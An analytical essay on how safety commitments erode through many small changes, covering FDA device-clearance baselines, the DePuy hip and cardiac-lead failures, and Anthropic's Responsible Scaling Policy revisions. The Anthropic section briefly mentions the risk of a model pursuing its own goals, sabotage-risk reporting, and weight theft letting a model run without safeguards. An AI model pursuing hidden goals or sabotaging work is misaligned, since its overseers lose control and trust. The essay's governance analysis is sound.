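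With software, it is also hard to decide what counts as one change. The FDA notes that an altered line of code isn't necessarily a change to the device. A new company logo could affect many software modules and make no difference to patients. But a complete rewrite of a central algorithm may need clearance even if the manufacturer claims the same performance and risks, because the rewrite could affect performance indirectly. The FDA also suggests looking at the tests, since the software may have changed more than the engineers thought if they had to alter their test scripts significantly.

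A small adjustment can matter more than a large rewrite. The FDA describes a surgical robot that stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. Because the robot stops too often, the manufacturer widens this tolerance, and its analysis shows that the new value is still safe. The change needs a new 510(k) anyway, because the tolerance is one of the controls that protect the patient from serious harm.

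Each time a manufacturer changes a device, the FDA recommends comparing it with a baseline, the version in the most recently cleared 510(k). If the FDA has never cleared a change to the device, the baseline is the version it first authorised, or the one on sale before 28 May 1976, when the present system began. The baseline stays fixed until the next clearance, and the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k) when the "cumulative effect of individual changes" reaches the threshold.

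The FDA includes a sample record to show how this works. The device is a cannula, a tube that connects a patient's blood vessels to a heart-lung machine, and it comes with a steel guidewire. The FDA cleared it in 2010, and the manufacturer changed the layout of the labelling in 2012. In 2020 the manufacturer wants to remove the coating from the guidewire because its supplier has stopped making the coated version. The record still compares the device with the one cleared in 2010, so it lists both changes. The manufacturer concludes that it needs no new clearance, partly because it has sold another cannula with the same uncoated steel.

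### A blood test that gets slightly worse

The cannula's two changes don't add up to anything significant. The following example, which is invented, shows a series that does.

A company sells a blood test for an infection. The FDA cleared it with a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it detects 95 of every 100 infected people. The company treats a loss of more than 2 percentage points as significant. (The FDA sets no such number and leaves the judgement to the manufacturer.) The company then makes three routine changes over several years:

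| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version (points) | Loss since cleared version (points) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version | 95.0% | – | – | – |
| Buffer solution from a new supplier | 94.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Writes a letter to file |
| New reagent container with a longer shelf life | 93.5% | 0.7 | 1.5 | Writes a letter to file |
| Faster software for the reading machine | 92.7% | 0.8 | 2.3 | Submits a new 510(k) |

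If each change were compared only with the version before it, the company would have written three letters to file, because no single change lowers sensitivity by more than 0.8 points. Under the FDA's method, which compares each change with the last cleared version, the third change takes the total drop over the threshold. After that change, the test would miss 73 of every 1,000 infected people, compared with 50 for the cleared version.

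Manufacturers often call this kind of submission a catch-up 510(k), because they use it to inform the FDA of changes previously recorded only in their own files. The company can't sell the test with the new software until the FDA clears it, but it can keep selling the version with the new buffer and container, since those changes were legitimate when it made them.

The new submission has to describe the changes that made it necessary and any other changes since the last clearance that the first 510(k) for the device would have covered. For example, it includes a changed warning even if the change didn't need clearance, but not a different resistor on a circuit board, because the original submission wouldn't have mentioned resistors. The FDA therefore gets a history of the device at the first submission's level of detail, and records of smaller changes stay in the company's files.

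The method also depends on measurements precise enough to detect the loss. If the company tests each version on 200 infected blood samples, chance alone gives the result a standard error of about 1.5 points. Such a test could not reliably distinguish a loss of 0.8 points from chance variation, and even the total loss of 2.3 points could be mistaken for it. The fixed baseline helps because the loss eventually becomes large enough to detect, but with small tests the company could be well past its threshold by then.

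Comparison with the cleared version can also miss a drop in performance that a moving baseline would catch. Suppose a first change raises a device's sensitivity from 95% to 96.5%, and a later one lowers it to 93.5%. The second change is a drop of 3 percentage points, but it leaves the device only 1.5 points below the cleared version. A company that looked only at the total change would write another letter to file. But the regulation refers to "a change or modification" that could significantly affect the device, so the company should probably submit a new 510(k) for the second change. The safest approach is to make both comparisons, as the FDA already recommends for simultaneous changes.

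### What a new clearance does to the baseline

Once the FDA clears the blood test at 92.7%, that version becomes the baseline. The earlier loss of 2.3 points no longer counts toward the limit, and the test can lose up to 2 more points before the company has to submit again.

Another sample record from the FDA shows the reset, although the agency uses it to illustrate something else. A company buys a plate-and-screw device that the FDA first cleared in 2010. The FDA cleared new plates in 2012 and new screws in 2014. The company now wants to put its own name and logo on the labelling, and it compares the device only with the 2014 version. The record lists the 2010 and 2012 clearances as history, but nobody has to assess how much the device has changed since 2010.

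A submission can also reset the count for changes unrelated to it. Suppose the company had applied after the second change for permission to use its blood test on children. If the FDA had agreed, the new baseline would have been 93.5%, and the first 1.5 points would have dropped out of the count. The FDA would at least have seen this loss, since a 510(k) for a blood test reports its sensitivity. But changes too minor to describe in the submission would also have become part of the baseline, without the FDA seeing them.

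A device manufacturer's count of changes restarts when the FDA finds the device equivalent to an older one, called the predicate, whereas the FAA's count of aircraft changes restarts when the affected area has met newer requirements. The restart isn't automatic for devices, because the FDA reviews the device and may refuse to clear it. But the review compares the device with the predicate, which can be the company's own previous version.

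If the company repeated the series of three changes four times, with a clearance after each series, the sensitivity would fall from 95% to 85.8%. The test would then miss 142 of every 1,000 infected people, nearly three times as many as at the start. An attentive reviewer would very likely object before then, but the rule on cumulative changes wouldn't stop the decline, because each submission would show a loss of only 2.3 points.

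### The ancestry of a hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL Acetabular Cup System, a hip replacement in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket, without requiring a clinical study. Two months later, the Australian registry of joint replacements reported that an unusual number of patients needed another operation to replace the implant. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed the implant replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year, beginning on 23 August according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011).

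*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then traced the implant's predicates using the FDA's public database and documents from its Freedom of Information Office. The search began with the devices that DePuy had named as predicates for the ASR XL, then moved to the predicates of those devices, and so on. It went back more than five decades and through 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 femoral heads and sleeves. A surgeon's blog post of the same title (2018) quotes the article at length.

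The researchers' main criticism was that nobody had assessed many of these ancestors for safety and effectiveness. Devices sold before 1976 could serve as predicates because they were already on the market. Surgeons had stopped using some other ancestors because the devices performed badly. Even a device that its manufacturer had voluntarily recalled could serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices. In the researchers' view, a clearance therefore meant only that a device was at least as safe and effective as its predicate.

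The ASR XL was in this system because of an exception that Congress meant to be temporary. In 1976 Congress divided devices into three classes. It intended the riskiest, class III, to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data from the manufacturer, but let them use the 510(k) route for the time being. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a timetable for ending the exception, but in December 2012 the exception still covered 19 types of device, including metal-on-metal hips. The researchers pressed the FDA to require premarket approval for these hips, as Medtech Insight reported in *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*, and the agency did so in 2016.

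The figure of 95 devices is a poor guide to the number of steps between the first device and the last, because a device can have several predicates and its ancestry can branch. If every device had two predicates and none appeared twice, six generations would be enough for 126 ancestors. Measuring how far the design had drifted would require comparing the ASR XL with particular ancestors, feature by feature or in the same wear test.

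It is even harder to tell whether the chain caused the failures. The researchers chose the ASR XL because it had failed, so their study is open to the same objection as studies of drift before accidents. Successful hip implants may have equally long chains of predicates. To show that long chains are dangerous, researchers would have to trace the predicates of many implants, both failed and successful, and check whether those with longer chains failed more often.

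Evidence about the implants themselves suggests more direct causes. An FDA analysis of metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had removed linked greater wear to factors including large heads, sockets that covered less of the head, wear at the joint between modular parts, and loading on the rim of the socket. The FDA thought some of the factors related to the surgeon or the patient, and warned that removed implants may not represent all patients. *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD*, a study at a hospital that had used the ASR XL in 225 hips, reports that head size and stem type independently affected the risk of a reaction to metal debris. The stems all came from DePuy. If the same socket was riskier with one stem than with another, part of the danger lay in the combination, which a separate assessment of each component could easily miss.

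The FDA also found that the failed implants had worn more than laboratory tests predicted. This seems more important than the length of the predicate chain, because an implant with only one predicate would have had the same problem if the FDA had cleared it based on similar laboratory tests. The predicate system let DePuy sell the implant without the clinical study that might have revealed the wear.

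### Cardiac implants and their supplements

Premarket approval requires stronger evidence at the start, but manufacturers can still change approved devices by applying for a supplement to the original approval. Unlike a letter to file, a supplement goes to the FDA, so the agency has at least some record of each change.

The type of supplement depends on the change. A panel-track supplement covers new uses and some major design changes, and is the only type that requires clinical data. Other major design changes go through a 180-day supplement and minor ones through a "real-time" supplement. Manufacturing changes usually need only a 30-day notice, and labelling changes that improve safety have a special route.

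Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, used the FDA's database to examine how this had worked for every pacemaker, defibrillator and similar implant approved between 1979 and 2012. They recorded the date, type and changes for each supplement (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, 2014) and counted the supplements to each original approval. There were only 77 original approvals in that period. According to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*, most of the new implants then in use had reached patients as supplements to one of them.

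Only 23% of the 180-day supplements that the FDA approved for device changes from 2010 to 2012 included new clinical evidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data*.

The best-known failures among these implants are two defibrillator leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead entered the market through a 180-day supplement, and St Jude Medical's Riata lead through a real-time supplement. Neither company had to test its lead in patients first. Medtronic recalled its lead in 2007 and St Jude Medical in 2011, because too many had failed. By then, doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of people, and several patients had died in cases linked to them. The original approval behind each lead dated from the mid-1990s and had 80 or more supplements by 2012.

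The leads show that a series of supplements can lead to a dangerous device, but they aren't clear examples of many small changes adding up. Each lead reached the market through one supplement, and a clinical trial of that change might have revealed the problem. The count of 80 also includes supplements approved after the recalls, and probably many changes to manufacturing. The Riata lead is more troubling for change control because it was approved through a real-time supplement, which is meant for minor changes.

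Rome and colleagues wrote that their results did not show that the FDA was "failing to review" supplements for safety and effectiveness, only that manufacturers rarely collected clinical data for them before sale. Fierce Healthcare also reported the FDA's defence that the supplement system benefits patients. Without it, a company with a better battery or a corrected fault might have to repeat a trial that takes years, while patients kept receiving the older version.

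### Modifications and recalls

The studies of the hip and the cardiac implants describe chains but don't test whether longer ones are more dangerous. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) tried to test this statistically in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*. They tracked supplements and recalls through the end of 2021 for all 373 devices that received an original premarket approval from 2008 to 2019. The devices had almost 10,800 supplements, about two-thirds of them 30-day notices. Only 132 were panel-track supplements, which require clinical data.

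Manufacturers recalled 97 of the devices, or 26%, at least once. On average, each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a recall in the most serious class. Design faults accounted for 29% of all recalls and more than half of the most serious ones.

This is better evidence than a single failed implant because it includes devices that were never recalled. But Dubin and colleagues say it can't prove causation. A widely used device may attract both more modifications and more fault reports. A badly designed device may need many corrections and still be recalled, in which case the poor design caused both the changes and the recall. The type of device also matters a lot. Devices with premarket approval have about three times the recall risk of those with 510(k) clearance, though few people would conclude that the stricter review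 makes them less safe.

The 28% figure also calls for some caution. Dubin and colleagues entered the square root of the cumulative number of supplements into their model, so the effect of one more supplement should depend on how many there were before. They also report a hazard ratio of 1.94 for panel-track supplements, which is outside its printed confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.70. This looks like a mix-up with the figure for cardiovascular devices in the same sentence, and it doesn't affect the main result.

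In one of their examples, the FDA approved a design change in 2010 to the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II heart pump. In 2012 the manufacturer, Thoratec, had to issue a recall in the most serious class because bend reliefs were becoming disconnected. The FDA's database contains both facts but doesn't connect them. Better evidence would require the agency to record which earlier change, or combination of changes, led to each recall. Researchers could then distinguish recalls caused by one bad modification from those caused by a gradual accumulation of changes.

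The New Jersey LCS, a total knee replacement from DePuy, went through 135 changes after its approval. The company then withdrew it because too many patients needed further surgery. The number of changes doesn't show whether the knee got gradually worse, whether a single change caused the problem, or whether the original design was at fault.

### The FDA's proposals on predicates

In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance on how manufacturers should choose a predicate. It recommended a device that the FDA had cleared using well-established methods and that continued to perform as safely and effectively as expected. The device should also have no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use, and should not have been recalled for a design fault. These recommendations address the complaint that a manufacturer could base a new implant on one that had already failed.

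But these are recommendations, and they would remain so in a final version. The law still lets a manufacturer use any predicate that is legally on the market. The draft also addresses the quality of the latest predicate, not the length of the chain behind it. In the invented example, the blood test at 92.7% could be an acceptable predicate because it has no recall, it performs as labeled, and the FDA cleared it by an established method. Only a comparison with the version at 95% would show the loss.

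A manufacturer might reasonably object that old devices make poor standards. A 1985 pacemaker isn't a useful comparison for one with wireless communication, and requiring the comparison could produce a lot of paperwork about features that no longer exist. The objection is much weaker for a property that every version shares, such as the sensitivity of a blood test or the wear of a hip joint. The manufacturer could report that one figure for the first cleared version and every version since.

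### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Devices that use AI make the problem more urgent, because their manufacturers may want to retrain the software every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

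The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer should compare the device with each modification against the unmodified device, explain how one modification might affect another, and describe the combined effect of all the modifications.

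The baseline for this assessment is the version the FDA authorised with the plan. The statute also requires that any device using the modified device as its predicate, including a later version of the same device, be compared with the version from before any changes under the plan. A manufacturer therefore can't retrain its software ten times under a plan and then use the tenth version as the predicate for the next clearance. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary predicates, although a new clearance can still establish a new version for later comparisons.

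A cumulative assessment made in advance is different from one made after the event. The manufacturer has to predict how changes will interact before it has made them, and with retraining it may not know exactly what the software will learn. Much then depends on the tests in the protocol. Suppose that a program for reading X-rays detects 95% of tumours, and the protocol lets the manufacturer release a retrained version if it is no more than 1 point worse than the one before. Five retrainings could bring the program down to 90%. If the protocol instead required at least 94% every time, the sixth version would have to be as good as the second. (These figures are invented too.)

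Even a fixed requirement can weaken if the manufacturer keeps using the same test images. A team that tries twenty retrained versions on one set of X-rays and releases the one with the best score will tend to choose a version that happens to suit those images. That version may score 94% on the test set and lower in hospitals. To keep the comparison valid, the manufacturer needs new images from time to time, and it should test both the originally authorised version and the latest one on them.

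## AI: four commitments traced through Anthropic's policy revisions

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to such frameworks, but each company writes its own and can revise it.

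At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The process has no threshold for the size of a change, so a new footnote goes through the same steps as a complete rewrite.

Anthropic compares each version of its policy with the previous one, so the baseline moves with every revision. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company records "the differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. Its revisions page (Anthropic, 2026) also lists marked-up comparisons with the previous version for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contain most of the changes described below. All the old versions are still online, so readers can compare the latest with the first themselves.

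### Pausing when safeguards are inadequate

In the first version, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and committed to pause development and deployment if it reached the next capability level before the required safeguards were ready. According to Williams and Freund, the only exception that referred to competitors was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

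Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protection. Rivals with weaker safeguards are far more common than imminent catastrophes. Yet Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment, and didn't list the new exception among the most notable changes.

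Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still contained the main promise. It begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0 in February 2026.

The two remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards and delay if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards,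 which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

Anthropic gives that race as its reason for the change. If one developer pauses and others don't, the company argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that a company that has to pause once it declares a model dangerous has an incentive not to do so.

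In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November 2026 it did something close to that. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it stopped general releases of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks. This came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that the policy's text is an imperfect guide to its conduct. But nobody outside Anthropic could have held it to this pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time.

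### How often Anthropic evaluates its models

The first policy allowed three months between evaluations. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found it had completed the latest round three days late. In version 2.0, it extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements after training. A fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, would also trigger an assessment.

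Anthropic explained that the three-month cycle had kept its teams running frequent tests when they should have been improving the tests. This is plausible, since a rushed test can miss a model's capabilities. But the change to the cycle was much bigger than a three-day delay would require.

The first policy also included something much like a safety margin. Anthropic was supposed to design its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the current model and a dangerous one. If a company retests after each fourfold increase, this buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. The review found that the tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect the test results.

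The review listed four shortfalls, and Anthropic loosened the rules it had failed to meet in two of them, the late tests and the missing buffer. An operator whose nuclear plant doesn't match its safety report can also ask to keep the plant as it is, but the NRC has to agree if the difference is large enough. Anthropic did at least disclose the shortfalls, which it judged to pose minimal risk.

Version 3.0 replaced the testing interval with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which include evaluations of its models. Version 3.4 has no fourfold trigger. Instead, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly more risk.

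In July 2026, Anthropic also allowed a Risk Report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 1 July describes the company as of 1 June, a change to a safeguard on 2 June might not appear in a report until 1 January, seven months later. Without the 30-day allowance, the longest wait would be six months.

The old three-month limit applied to testing and the new seven-month limit applies to publication, so the two can't be compared directly. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The public learns more than it did in 2023, but can no longer hold the company to a fixed testing schedule.

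### Defining the next safety level in advance

The first policy required Anthropic to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Such a rule helps because the company decides what counts as dangerous before it has a finished and valuable model to sell.

In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It would instead argue that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. In version 2.1, in March 2025, it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests. Anthropic said in the changelog that thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels and that the commitment "would add unnecessary complexity". It promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

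The changelog clearly records this exchange, but Anthropic's web page describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise without the old one it replaced.

Version 3.0 went further, according to Williams and Freund, by specifying safeguards for only the next level beyond current capabilities, whereas older versions covered the next two. They add that Anthropic had never clearly defined the highest of the old standards. The company now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

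This commitment also supported the promise to pause. A promise to pause when safeguards are missing is easier to enforce if people know in advance which tests the model must not fail and which safeguards it needs. When Anthropic dropped the requirement to define the next tests, it weakened the promise to pause without changing its wording. A reviewer who checked each commitment separately could easily have missed the connection.

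The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research show how hard it is to keep such definitions stable. Version 2.1 had two, and the lower was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 no longer contained that threshold.

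The remaining threshold was AI progress at twice its earlier pace. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress and not the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling progress. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated the work but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic described both edits as bringing the text closer to what it had intended. Both also resolved an ambiguity in favour of the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet.

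Two of Anthropic's actions count against the suspicion that it moved a threshold because its models were about to cross it. It published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 that covered similar ground to an affirmative case. Then, on 10 November 2026, it stated in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the remaining threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would probably not have declared it met on those grounds.

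### Which attackers security must withstand

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. The policy therefore specifies which kinds of thieves Anthropic's security should be able to stop.

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-2, its standard for less dangerous models, cover "scaled" attacks and distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy of a model on its answers. The company reasoned that models at this level weren't yet capable of serious harm.

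Version 2.2, in May 2025, widened the exclusions from the stricter ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government or under pressure from one. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting independently of any state. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" that amended a footnote.

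The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said this was more likely to happen because someone had found a way around the safeguards than because someone had stolen the weights, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. The company may be right about the probabilities, but a single thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model.

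In version 3.0, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security but changed the next standard, RAND Security Level 4, from its own commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. This standard is meant to prevent governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to such industry-wide recommendations alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers are stricter about insiders than its own standard. The company thinks that once AI can dramatically accelerate research, developers should be able to stop malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic now says that it has reached this capability threshold, so the stricter recommendation already applies to it. According to Scripps News, the company is using the delay in training to set up computing systems that better protect the weights.

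### The commitments side by side

The table lists the versions in which Anthropic changed each commitment.

| Version | Commitment | Reason given | Compared with previous version | Compared with version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | | | | |
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready, except in an "extreme emergency" | – | – | – |
| 2.0 (2024) | Pause, but safeguards may be lowered if a rival lacks "equivalent" ones | None in the changelog | Weaker | Weaker |
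| 3.0 (2026) | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| 3.1 (2026) | The same, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Clarity | Same | Much weaker |
| **Evaluation** | | | | |
| 1.0 (2023) | Every three months, with a sixfold buffer | – | – | – |
| 2.0 (2024) | After six months of improvements or "4× Effective Compute", with no fixed buffer | Better tests, immature science | Weaker | Weaker |
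| 3.0 (2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months | A fuller account of overall risk | Mixed | Looser schedule, more disclosure |
| 3.4 (2026) | Reports may be up to 30 days out of date | More thorough reports | Slightly weaker | Looser schedule, more disclosure |
| **Next safety level** | | | | |
| 1.0 (2023) | Define the next level's tests by the time models reach the present one | – | – | – |
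| 2.0 (2024) | Argue that models are "sufficiently far" from thresholds, without prespecified tests | Fixed tests may miss risks or be too cautious | Less specific | Less specific |
| 2.1 (2025) | Reconsider thresholds when safeguards are upgraded | "Unnecessary complexity" | Weaker | Weaker |
| 3.0 (2026) | Describe the argument that developers should make at the next thresholds | Lists of controls are "overly rigid" | Weaker | Much weaker |
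| **Attackers** | | | | |
| 1.0 (2023) | ASL-2 covers scaled attacks and distillation | – | – | – |
| 2.0 (2024) | ASL-2 no longer covers them | Models at this level are not dangerous enough | Weaker | Weaker |
| 2.2 (2025) | ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Weaker | Weaker |
| 3.0 (2026) | ASL-3 stays, and protection against states becomes a recommendation | One company can't commit to it alone | Weaker for future models | Weaker |

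Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly in one large step. It announced version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, and newspapers reported the change at once. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, for example, called it "a dramatic shift". The change is as plain in a comparison with version 2.2 as in a comparison with the first version, so a moving baseline did not hide it.

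The other three commitments had already weakened by May 2025, when version 2.2 came out. It differed from version 2.1 by only one footnote. Since the first version, however, Anthropic had doubled the testing interval, dropped the sixfold buffer and the duty to define the next level's tests, required security to withstand fewer attackers, and widened the exception to the pause. It made these changes in three updates and called two of them minor. This is cumulative erosion in the sense used for nuclear plants and blood tests, although three updates are a short series and version 2.0 was itself a substantial revision.

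The case for cumulative erosion is strongest for the next safety level and for security, where every change went in the same direction. It is weaker for evaluation, because the Risk Reports restored part of what earlier changes had removed.

### What Anthropic added

The revisions added requirements as well as weakening some commitments. In version 2.0, Anthropic introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards and expanded the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer. In version 2.1, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

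The Risk Reports are probably the most important addition in version 3.0. Anthropic must use them to assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If its case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, so the baseline again moves with each report. It uses the same baseline for the policy itself. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a section on policy changes "since the most recent Risk Report".

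The Frontier Safety Roadmap, also new in version 3.0, is a public list of non-binding goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals less ambitious merely because it can't meet them, and it keeps old goals online so readers can check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat all the participants in its public bug bounty programme.

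Outside review has grown in small steps. Version 3.0 required it only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction in its public reports. But in the same version it reduced the number of its staff who must see the fully unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

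The first results suggest that outside review can be more than a formality. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the August report's section on automated research with access to a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

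### Whether the revision was justified

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to support it on balance. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk from its own models. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. They also think it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy.

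They still object that a pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk while justifying the release won't have the same effect. They add that other companies may weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that, since Anthropic wasn't going to keep its promises, it was right to say so. But he thinks people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future trust and coordination harder. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

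These positions can both be right because they address different questions. Williams and Freund mostly ask whether the new policy is better than the old one would have been in practice, while Mowshowitz asks what Anthropic owes to people who believed the old one.

The argument from honesty also fits some changes better than others. It works for a promise that Anthropic could keep only by falling far behind its competitors. Defining the next level's tests in advance would have taken staff time, but it's hard to see how it would have put the company far behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment as impractical, almost a year before it rewrote the policy because of its competitors.

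Another view is that actions matter more than the text. When the critic Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about the company, Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as its support for export controls and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost. They are good evidence of what the company's leaders value now, but a written commitment is supposed to protect against changes in the leaders or in the pressures on them.

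### Other developers

In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, researchers at SaferAI published a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

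They also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". They point out that when a company publishes no changelog with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Anthropic's changelog is therefore an advantage, even though it leaves some things out.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a commitment can earn credit without being a good one. The study is more useful for explaining why weakening is hard to see. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Such frameworks have no numerical limit like the 75 rem guideline for a fuel handling accident, so each revision can change what the company means by "acceptable" without exceeding a stated limit.

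The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reached a harsher conclusion in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

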